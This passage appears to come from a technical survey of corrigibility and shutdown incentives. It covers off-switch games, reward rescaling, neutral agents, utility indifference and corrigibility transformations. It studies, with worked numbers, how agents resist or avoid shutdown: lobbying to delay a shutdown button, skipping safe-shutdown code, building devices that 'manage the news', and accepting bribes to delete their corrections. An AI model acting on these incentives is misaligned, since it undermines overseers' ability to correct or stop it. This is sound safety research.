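A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Deferring avoids the losses that acting would risk and keeps the gains that switching off would give up. Δ is the smaller of these two expected amounts.

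Suppose U is 4 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 2.4, so Δ is 0.4. A robot that is 99% sure U is 4 would still defer, although Δ would be only 0.01. Deferring helps only if the human's choice carries information about U. If lightning triggered the switch at random, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

### Why the theorem needs no shared unit

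Each possible value of U comes from a different hypothesis about what the human wants, and each hypothesis has a utility function with an arbitrary zero and unit.

Setting the utility of shutdown to 0 under every hypothesis does not change how the options compare. Suppose the action is worth 104 and shutdown 100 under the first hypothesis, and 49 and 50 under the second. Subtracting 100 from the first pair and 50 from the second gives the example above. The expected value of every option falls by 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, so the differences between them stay the same. Shaping the reward under each hypothesis with its own potential also shifts every option's expected value equally, because all three options begin in the same state.

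Rescaling the hypotheses separately does change some comparisons, as the table shows.

| Change | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Multiply both hypotheses by 10 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Multiply only the first by 10 | 23.6 | 0 | 24 | 0.4 |
| Multiply only the second by 10 | −1.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Deferring is the best option in every row. If the robot couldn't defer, it would act in the first three rows and switch itself off in the last, even though the best action under each hypothesis stays the same. The choice between acting and switching off therefore has the same weakness as POWER and minimax regret.

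Deferring to a rational human avoids the problem because it is at least as good as the alternatives under every hypothesis. The robot never has to weigh a gain under one hypothesis against a loss under another, so it doesn't need a common unit or exact probabilities. The size of Δ still depends on the units, so a larger Δ doesn't by itself show that one robot is more corrigible than another.

The theorem also assumes that asking has no cost. If asking costs 0.1, the robot in the example still defers, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. If we divide the utilities by 10 and leave the cost alone, Δ before the cost is 0.04 and the robot stops asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) addresses this problem for a robot that infers a person's utility from choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes. Utility inferred this way "lacks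 an absolute scale", so the paper sets the cost of a message to a fraction of the size of the status quo's utility. This cost scales with the utilities, but it changes if we add a constant to all of them, as AUP's divisor SCALE did.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisy human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

The human is almost perfectly rational when β is close to 0 and chooses between the two options almost at random when β is very large. For any given β, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The table still uses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two hypotheses.

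| U | β | Human allows the good action | Human allows the bad action | Δ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or −1 | 1 | 98% | 27% | +0.25 | Defer |
| 0.4 or −0.1 | 1 | 60% | 48% | −0.08 | Act |
| 0.4 or −0.1 | 0.1 | 98% | 27% | +0.02 | Defer |
| 40 or −1 | 10 or 1 | 98% | 27% | −0.14 | Act |

In the second row, dividing U by 10 while keeping β at 1 makes the robot stop deferring. β has the same unit as U and sets how large the stakes must be before the human becomes reliable. When U equals β, the human makes the right choice 73% of the time. Shrinking U alone therefore describes a different person, one who can barely tell the good action from the bad one. The third row divides both by 10, which describes the original person in new units, and the robot defers again. A designer who rescales all utilities to the range from 0 to 1 but keeps a β estimated on the old scale could accidentally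 remove the robot's incentive to defer.

Any claim that a robot is uncertain "enough" to defer therefore has to state the uncertainty relative to β. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ²E[π'] − |μ|P(C).

Here π' is the slope of π, which shows how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in the human's choice, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. With μ and β both equal to 1, the robot defers once σ exceeds about 1.4. If we measure utility in units a hundred times smaller, the threshold becomes about 140. Making the robot more uncertain can also make it less useful.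 In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when σ matched what the evidence supported.

### Whose mistakes set the unit

We can't measure β just by watching how often a person makes mistakes, because we can infer only the ratio U/β from their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating how rational someone is requires a calibration reward function, one whose values are already known. The usual convention is to set β to 1, which measures utility in units of the person's own noise. Skalse and colleagues show that fixing β in this way leaves no freedom to rescale the reward.

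This convention is enough for a single common factor, since the sign of Δ depends only on ratios. It is a stronger assumption when the robot is unsure which kind of person it is dealing with. In the last row of the table, the first hypothesis describes someone with ten times as much at stake and ten times the β. This person behaves exactly like the one in the first row, but the robot now acts without asking. Setting β to 1 for everybody rules out this hypothesis by assuming that people who make mistakes equally often have the same amount at stake.

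The reason the verdict flips is that a noisy human sometimes stops a good action. When E[U] is positive, the robot defers only if

P(bad) × P(stopped, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(stopped, if good) × average gain.

In the first row, the left side is 0.29 and the right side is 0.04. Multiplying both U and β under the first hypothesis by any factor above about 6.8 reverses the inequality. With a rational human, the right side is always zero, so the choice of units can't reverse the inequality.

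*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the robot's choice from five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average gain when it is, the average loss when it is negative, and the human's reliability in each of those two cases. The paper groups all positive values of U together, and likewise all negative ones, on the grounds that positive rescaling never affects how people play a game. This is true when everyone knows U, but here the robot has to average over both groups, so the size of U still affects its choice through the average gain and loss. The five numbers are also enough to determine the choice only if the human's reliability doesn't vary with the size of U within each group, and the noisy human described above is more reliable when U is further from zero.

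### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps a user delete files. The user has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The robot has either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the user knows the version, only the robot knows which code it has, and all four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer.

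If the robot always defers, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and stopping it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average can rise to 1.75 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The robot then sometimes bypasses the user, even though the user is rational and the two share a goal.

Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. These results hold for all payoffs, so rescaling can't affect them. When neither condition holds, whether the robot defers depends on the payoffs, and more information can make it defer less. Another version of the example, with three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely kinds of code, shows this.

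| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot defers with both kinds of code. If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is to run code A without asking and defer only with code B.

The game's mathematics stays the same if the rows represent three kinds of user, each with a different goal and aware of what it is. Each row's payoffs then have their own arbitrary unit. Here are the total payoffs of three plans over the six combinations when the user knows the row.

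| Plan | Original payoffs | Rows multiplied by 1, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defer with both | 7 | 15 |
| Run A, defer with B | 8 | 16 |
| Run B, defer with A | 5 | 17 |

Every user still wants the same code to run, but the robot now asks about the code it used to run without asking and runs the code it used to ask about. The theorem therefore stops being immune to separate rescaling as soon as both sides have private information, even if the human never makes a mistake.

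Bypassing the user gives users the highest average payoff here, but that may not make it acceptable. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a concern.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines private information with a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf is about to give way, so fetching an item is worth −840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the job is safe and worth 430, which gives it an expected value of 49, so she would let it go ahead. The robot expects this answer and doesn't ask, and the shelf probably falls. If both understand a question from the robot as a warning, she stops the job when it asks. The penalty for asking is 100, so under that agreement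 the robot should ask if it gives a probability above 100/840, or about 0.12, to her having these preferences. If we divided the payoffs by 10 but left the penalty at 100, the robot would never ask.

### Doubts about relying on deference

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the theorem's assumptions are too strong for a safety guarantee. One assumption is that agents always value free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly, can rationally refuse free information.

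Another assumption is that the human's answer reveals what the human wants. Neth imagines a robot that may book a hotel for Alice and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. It would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then ignore it, but a robot that defers, rather than just learns, has to do what the human says.

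Unlike β, ε is a probability and has no unit, so multiplying all the utilities by 10 leaves the threshold at 1.2%. But multiplying only the negative ones by 10 raises it to about 11%. The game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down the correct reward function. Neth's main complaint is that with misleading answers they need a good prior over possible utilities instead, which may be just as hard. The rescaling example shows that they also need to choose how the units of those utilities compare.

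A robot arguably shouldn't always defer to an unreliable human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Neth replies that ignoring people is reasonable only if the robot's prior is reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example where it isn't. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and the alternative is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1. A programming error turns the minus into a plus, so the robot rates the action above the alternative for both values of θ. No instruction can change which action it prefers, and when θ is 1 the human loses 50. The theorem holds under positive rescaling of the reward, but that doesn't protect against a reversed sign.

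Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

Some apparent mistakes may come from forcing people to choose between options they can't compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person in this position may choose differently on different days, which looks like noise to the robot. They propose giving the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This priority survives multiplying the task's utility by any positive factor, whereas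 a finite weight can be overturned. For example, if obeying is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 10, the robot obeys, but multiplying the task's utility by 20 makes it disobey.

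## Constant rewards and compensation for shutdown

In the off-switch game, setting the value of shutdown to 0 under every hypothesis was harmless because it shifted all the robot's options equally. In reinforcement learning, shutdown often has value 0 by default, because the episode ends and the rewards stop. The agent then prefers to keep running if running has positive value, and adding a constant to every reward can change the sign of that value.

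### When stopping pays nothing

Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 can either finish a task in one step for a reward of 1 or linger forever for a reward of 0 per step. Finishing ends the episode and turns the agent off. Finishing is better under these rewards, but adding 0.2 to every step makes lingering worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 and finishing worth only 1.2. If the agent also receives 0.2 per step after it is turned off, finishing is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3, so it is again the better choice.

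| Rewards | Finish | Linger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 added to each step until the episode ends | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.2 added to each step forever | 3 | 2 |

In the middle row, any constant above 1/9 would make the agent linger. A negative constant can make an agent abandon worthwhile work to stop the losses. Positive rescaling is safe because it leaves a value of 0 at 0.

The theorem on potential shaping explains the failure. When an episode ends after T steps, the return includes a leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), that depends on when the agent stops. The potential must therefore be 0 at every terminal state for shaping to be safe whatever the agent does.

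A constant shift of 0.2 corresponds to a potential of −2 everywhere, which breaks this rule. Setting the potential to 0 at the end and keeping it at −2 elsewhere adds 2 to the reward for the last step and 0.2 to the reward for every other step. Finishing is then worth 3 again. The agent receives all its future constants as a lump sum when it finishes, so it has no reason to keep going for them.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found an extreme case of this bias. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and related agents. The probabilities such an agent assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that for an agent maximising value, this chance of death is equivalent to a chance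 of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1. If someone subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent seeks death. For example, with γ = 0.9, a life with a reward of 0.5 per step has a value of 5 before the shift and −5 after it, while death has a value of 0 in both cases. Martin and colleagues call the result surprising because agents normally behave the same way after a positive linear change to their rewards. Any claim that an agent "resists shutdown" is ambiguous in the same way if it doesn't specify the reward for being off.

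### Comparing only lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents for which such constants make no difference. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under the proposed condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), the agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

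A bonus that depends only on trajectory length can't affect these preferences, because the agent has preferences only between trajectories of equal length, and those receive the same bonus.

In practice, an agent doesn't know how long it will run, so it has to choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Resisting shutdown makes a long life more likely, but allowing shutdown never makes one impossible. With some further conditions on how the agent handles lotteries, Thornley proves that it prefers option X to option Y whenever

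Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ).

Here Xₗ is the lottery that X offers if the agent's life has length l, uₗ is the expected utility of that lottery, and the sums run over all possible lengths. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the sums. The agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect them, a property that Thornley calls *Neutrality+*.

Adding a bonus b(l) to every trajectory of length l adds Σ b(l) to both sides, so it cancels. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown, which gives it 1 paperclip now and a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more, or it can spend that first paperclip's worth of resources on resisting, which raises the chance of survival to 90%. The table shows how adding a constant to each step before shutdown affects an agent that maximises its expected total and one that satisfies Neutrality+.

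| Added per step | Expected total: allow | Expected total: resist | Sum over lengths: allow | Sum over lengths: resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 7 | 5 |
| −2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2 | −4 |

The expected-total agent resists shutdown in the first two rows and allows it in the third. The neutral agent allows shutdown in every row, by a margin of 2.

The same cancellation keeps shaping that breaks the rule about terminal states from affecting neutral agents' choices. If all the states in which the agent is off have the same potential, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends only on trajectory length. However, a bonus for each step in which the agent is *working* would affect its choices. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so that a neutral robot still has reason not to get hit by a car. A robot lying broken in the road hasn't received the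 signal, so its trajectory is as long as a working robot's, but it stops getting the bonus.

### The unit that Neutrality+ needs

Adding up utilities across lengths requires a common unit. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can either take $1 now or invest, which earns nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two possible lengths, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3. If we multiply the utilities for the shorter length by 3, taking the dollar scores 3 + 1 = 4, which is higher than the 3 for investing.

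Thornley uses an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey to fix the unit of utility from the agent's own choices. Consider two gambles that each give a short or a long life with equal probability. The first pays an extra dollar only if the life is short, and the second pays one only if it is long. If the agent is indifferent between them, a dollar adds the same utility at both lengths. Designers can train the agent to be indifferent at any exchange rate they choose between dollars in a short life and dollars in a long one. If a dollar counts twice as much in a short life, the agent acts as if short lives were twice as likely.

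Rescaling the utilities for one length therefore changes behaviour, and an observer could detect the change. This is an advantage over POWER, where separate rescaling changed the ranking of states although every agent behaved as before. In the paperclip example, the exchange rate doesn't matter because allowing shutdown is better at both lengths.

### Objections to neutral agents

An agent that ignores the chance of a longer life can miss out on reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of an agent collecting two coins in a small grid. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect both coins, while a neutral agent chooses between the short and long games at random. If the short game allows time for one coin, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins. If the long game put 100 coins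 within reach, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100, and Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) deliberately train this random behaviour by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same game length. Once deployed, the agent faces lotteries in which both lengths are possible. It no longer chooses at random, and the loss can be larger. If pressing the button costs a coin and raises the chance of the long game from 1% to 99%, a neutral agent doesn't press it. It averages about 2 coins instead of about 98.

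Agents in such experiments can still score perfectly on *usefulness*, which Thorstad explains as the number of coins collected divided by the most possible in a game of that length. This score is less robust than the agents' preferences. An agent that collects one of two available coins in a five-step game scores 1/2, but a bonus of 1 per step would raise its score to 6/7. The accompanying *neutrality* score measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over lengths. It uses no rewards and passes every test.

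Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful because they can make long-term investments, as the $3 example shows. They only refuse to give something up to run longer. That restriction seems tolerable where people decide how long the agent runs, since they can leave it on whenever it is doing well. It is much worse for an agent that has to keep itself running without supervision. Thorstad also questions whether the restriction is necessary, because an agent that cares about people's preferences may treat a request to shut down as a sign that continuing would do harm.

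A second objection is that neutral agents are reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Either way it earns another $100 if it survives, but its chance of surviving is 99% after working and only 1% after stealing. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more at each trajectory length. Designers can't deter it with a bonus for staying on, however large, because the bonus cancels when the agent compares the two options at the same length.

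Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this agent at least lets them shut it down and retrain it. For instance, they could retrain it to value the theft at $0 rather than $2, and it would then choose to work. The reply works if the harm done before shutdown is small enough to repair.

The safety guarantee also holds only if resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley considers an agent that regards surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power. It expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives, instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley expects it to resist openly and with little effort, because surviving after a feeble effort would be even better evidence of power, and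 hiding the effort would use up resources. In the example, a feeble effort raises the chance of survival by only 0.0001.

### A fixed payment for shutting down

An older approach keeps the probabilities of shutdown in the calculation and tries to make shutdown worth as much to the agent as carrying on. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study this approach in a model where the agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The utility function U_N describes the agent's normal work, and U_S rewards it for shutting down safely. The simplest design uses U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N otherwise.

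Rescaling or shifting either function doesn't change the preferences that function represents on its own, but it does change the behavior of an agent that combines the two. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept other losses to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if shutdown is worth too little to it, and to get the button pressed if shutdown is worth too much.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either action reduces the value of normal work to 9. If the agent receives a reward of h for shutting down, doing neither is worth 5 + 0.5h. Lowering the chance is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1h, which is more if h is below 7.75. Raising it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9h, which is more if h is above 10.25. The agent therefore prefers to do neither when h is between 7.75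 and 10.25. This range narrows as manipulation reduces the value of normal work by less. If the reduction is 0.1, the range is about 9.8 to 10.0.

Multiplying U_N by 10 moves the first range to between 77.5 and 102.5, so a compensation of 10, which was safe before, now gives the agent a strong reason to resist shutdown. The right compensation also changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery gains a reason to avoid it.

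### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed correcting an AI's utility function so that it always values two outcomes equally. He imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. If the AI doesn't care whether the explosives go off, it has no reason to seize the detonator, even if it means to do harm. Designers can arrange this without understanding the rest of the AI's goals.

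In the version by Soares and colleagues, an agent whose button someone presses receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses. The second takes away the utility it expects from shutting down. If p is the probability of a press after action a, the value of a is

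(1 − p)E[U_N | no press, a] + p(E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)).

Substituting f(a) turns the second bracket into E[U_N | no press, a], the same quantity as in the first term. The probabilities add up to 1, so the value of the action is simply

E[U_N | no press, a].

Before the press, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. After a press, f(a) is a constant that the agent's next action can't change, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

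Rescaling U_N and U_S separately changes neither choice, nor does adding a constant to either function. U_S doesn't appear in the value of the first action, and multiplying U_N by a positive number multiplies the value of every first action by that number. The calculation requires both outcomes to be possible, since an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Armstrong therefore recommended tying the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't reduce to zero.

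### Why the agent neglects its button

Because U_S drops out, the agent has no reason to make sure it can shut down properly. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button takes a little extra effort. In the table, skipping that work raises normal utility by 0.1 and lowers shutdown utility by 1,000.

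| First action | U_N if no press | U_S if press | Correction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the shutdown code | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Skip it | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

The agent skips the code because the correction compensates it in full for the disaster. If the disaster were a hundred times worse, the correction would grow to match. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up any normal utility, however little, to keep its shutdown behaviour intact.

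A fixed payment of 10 would solve this particular problem. If the chance of a press is 50%, writing the code is worth 10 and skipping it is worth about −490. But the result depends on the unit of U_S. Dividing U_S by 100,000 makes skipping the code worth 10.045, so the agent skips it again.

The failure and the invariance are therefore hard to separate. An agent that will spend some effort on its button, but not unlimited effort, has to trade normal utility against shutdown utility, which requires an exchange rate between them. A rule that gave shutdown absolute priority would also survive separate rescaling, but Soares and colleagues warn that an agent following it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

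*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant called *causal indifference*, which evaluates the agent's utility as if something outside its control had set the instruction. This agent still has no reason to influence the button, but it prepares for both possibilities and avoids building machines that ignore shutdown. However, it has to weight the two possibilities. With equal weights, the agent in the table writes the code, but it stops writing it if U_S is divided by 100,000. Carey and Everitt add that a causally indifferent agent has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

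Utility indifference has another flaw, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected value is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives the arm a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button prevented tails. Rescaling can't fix this, because it multiplies both values by the same positive number.

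Neutral agents can also manage the news. In Thornley's example, the agent can build a robot that will block shutdown in some outcomes but not others, which raises the agent's score over the two possible lengths from 4.5 to about 5.3. Thornley's main reply is that building robots costs money. By the same calculation, any cost above about 42 cents would deter the agent.

The two proposals differ when an agent will probably shut down soon. An indifferent agent ignores this and makes investments it is unlikely to complete. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists such "effective disbelief" in an event as one use of these methods. A neutral agent can account for the likelihood of a short life if its designers have set the exchange rates between lengths accordingly.

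### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated both a fixed payment and a recomputed correction. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps with γ = 0.9. In each step it can build 10 cars, either petrol or electric. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 and each electric car earns 1. At the end of the sixth step, the public decides against petrol cars and presses a button, after which each petrol car earns −2. The agent can also build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

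Without any correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman tried to stop this by changing the reward for an electric car after the press. Each lobbying action moved the press by 0.6 steps.

| Reward per electric car after the press | Agent's lobbying |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | For a later press |
| 2.0 | None |
| 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 | For an earlier press |

Only a reward of 2.0 worked, because electric cars then earn as much after the press as petrol cars did before it. The agent makes one fewer car when it lobbies, so nearby values should also work, roughly 1.7 to 2.3 if we ignore discounting. If petrol cars earned 20 before the press instead of 2, the reward for electric cars afterwards would have to rise to 20. Designers would need to set this reward correctly before starting the agent. Holtman notes that if people chose the reward at the time of the press, the agent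 could lobby them about that choice instead.

In Holtman's solution, the agent computes the correction itself when somebody presses the button. It receives a one-time reward equal to the value it could have obtained under its normal rewards minus the value it can obtain under the new ones. With 19 steps left, building petrol cars under the normal rewards would be worth about 173 and building electric cars under the new ones is worth about 86.5, so the one-time reward is about 86.5.

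| Change | Value under normal rewards | Value under new rewards | Payment | Total after the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173.0 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 173.0 |
| Double the normal rewards | 346.0 | 86.5 | 259.5 | 346.0 |
| Multiply the new rewards by 10 | 173.0 | 864.9 | −691.9 | 173.0 |

The last column always equals the value under normal rewards, so the agent gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed. In the simulation, the agent stopped lobbying at each of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compared, from 0.2 to 5 steps per action.

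The correction doesn't cancel other incentives to press or disable the button. The agent did one of these when it also raised car production in that step by 1%, but left the button alone when either action lowered production by 1%. The threshold between these cases is a ratio of car production, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change it. Holtman suggests building the button so that interfering with it always takes substantial resources.

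Holtman also disputes part of the finding that indifferent agents neglect their shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues treat the utility function as something outside the world that the agent can't alter. Holtman's agent can rewrite its own reward function, but it has a reason to protect the part that applies after the press. The compensation term subtracts what an agent following the new rewards would earn. If the agent rewrites itself to go on building petrol cars, it earns much less than that, and nothing makes up the difference. The agent has no such reason to keep the heavy machinery's shutdown code, because leaving it out lowers what *any* agent could earn after a press. The amount subtracted falls too, so the agent is compensated as before.

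The agent will still give up this protection if offered enough in return. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6, then went back to lobbying. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. Because the penalty is fixed, its strength depends on the scale of the other rewards. If they were ten times larger, 506 cars would be enough.

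## Corrigibility defined by optimal actions or by information

Unlike Holtman's fixed penalty, some definitions of corrigibility depend only on which actions are best, not on the size of any reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a definition of this kind and a method for building goals that meet it.

### What a guarantee of persistence would change

Hudson includes the agent's goal, meaning its reward function and discount factor, in the state of the environment, so that people can change it. Shutdown counts as replacing the goal with that of shutting down at once. Designers choose the channels through which people may change the goal, and changes made through them are called *proper updates*. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives proper updates, in any selection of states, would not change which actions are optimal in any state. Agents that seek updates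 fail this test, as do agents that avoid them.

Suppose a robot can start a task for a reward of 10, or first unplug its off switch, which lowers its reward by 1. Either way, it also chooses whether to accept a request to stop. People will certainly ask it to stop unless it unplugs the switch, and stopping gives a reward of 0. The last column shows a transformed goal, which the next part explains.

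| Action | Original goal | Original goal, certain to persist | Transformed goal, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, reject requests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Start, accept requests | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Unplug, reject requests | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug, accept requests | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the only optimal action is to start and reject requests. If the goal were certain to persist, accepting them would also be optimal. The set of optimal actions differs between the two cases, so the original goal isn't corrigible.

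Rescaling and shaping preserve the optimal actions whatever the transition probabilities are. Hudson's definition compares optimal actions under two sets of transition probabilities, so neither change affects whether an agent counts as corrigible. This remains true when a different goal controls the agent after an update, because the shaping identities hold for every policy. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the result either, since the original reward function still applies to what happens after shutdown. These results require the environment to treat the agent the same way however its designers write its goal. If people placed more trust in agents with smaller numbers in their reward functions, for example, agents with equivalent goals could be treated differently.

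### Rewarding an action as if the agent rejected updates

Hudson's transformation gives the agent a free option to reject updates, sets its discount factor to 0, and replaces its reward with

R_C(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject)

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ.

Here Q is the action-value under the original goal and δ is a positive bonus. Since the agent can reject updates without losing reward, it has no reason under these Q-values to give up reward to avoid them. With a discount factor of 0 the agent is *myopic*: it cares only about the immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. The bonus then makes accepting better than rejecting. The agent gets the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

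Hudson's proof that the new goal is corrigible uses the fact that the reward depends only on what would happen if the agent rejected updates. Guaranteeing that the goal persists changes nothing in that case. The agent also takes the same actions as under the original goal, apart from accepting updates, so it performs equally well until an update arrives. This assumes that the environment doesn't respond to which goal the agent has. The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 adds that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance.

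Tripling the original reward and shaping it with a potential of 7 in the robot's current state changes the last column of the table to 23, 24, 20 and 21. Starting the task and accepting requests is still best. Shaping has to come before the transformation, though. A designer who adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the transformed reward has to use the transformed reward's discount factor of 0. Using the original 0.95 would reward a myopic agent for moving to states with high potential.

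Any positive δ works in theory, because the same Q-value appears in both lines and cancels when the agent compares them. Hudson notes that this holds however inaccurate the Q-value is, as long as training uses one estimate for both. If a network estimates them separately and each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, only a δ above 2ε guarantees that the agent accepts. For example, a δ of 8 is enough for errors of up to 3, but if the designer multiplies the original reward by 10 and the errors grow in proportion, δ has to exceed 60. Even with a shared estimate, the agent may take a long time to learn the effect of a small δ when the estimated differences between actions are large and noisy.

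A larger δ doesn't help if the robot misjudges the value of unplugging the switch. If it overestimates that value by more than 1, it will unplug the switch and accept any requests that still reach it. If unplugging doesn't reduce the robot's reward, it ties with starting the task directly, and the goal still counts as corrigible. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channels for updates does reduce the reward.

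Hudson's extension to agents that build other agents depends more directly on the scale of the reward. It subtracts a penalty from the Q-value of any action that creates an incorrigible agent, and the penalty must exceed the most that such an action could gain over an acceptable one. Rescaling the original reward therefore changes the required penalty, but shaping doesn't.

### Gridworlds and a coding test

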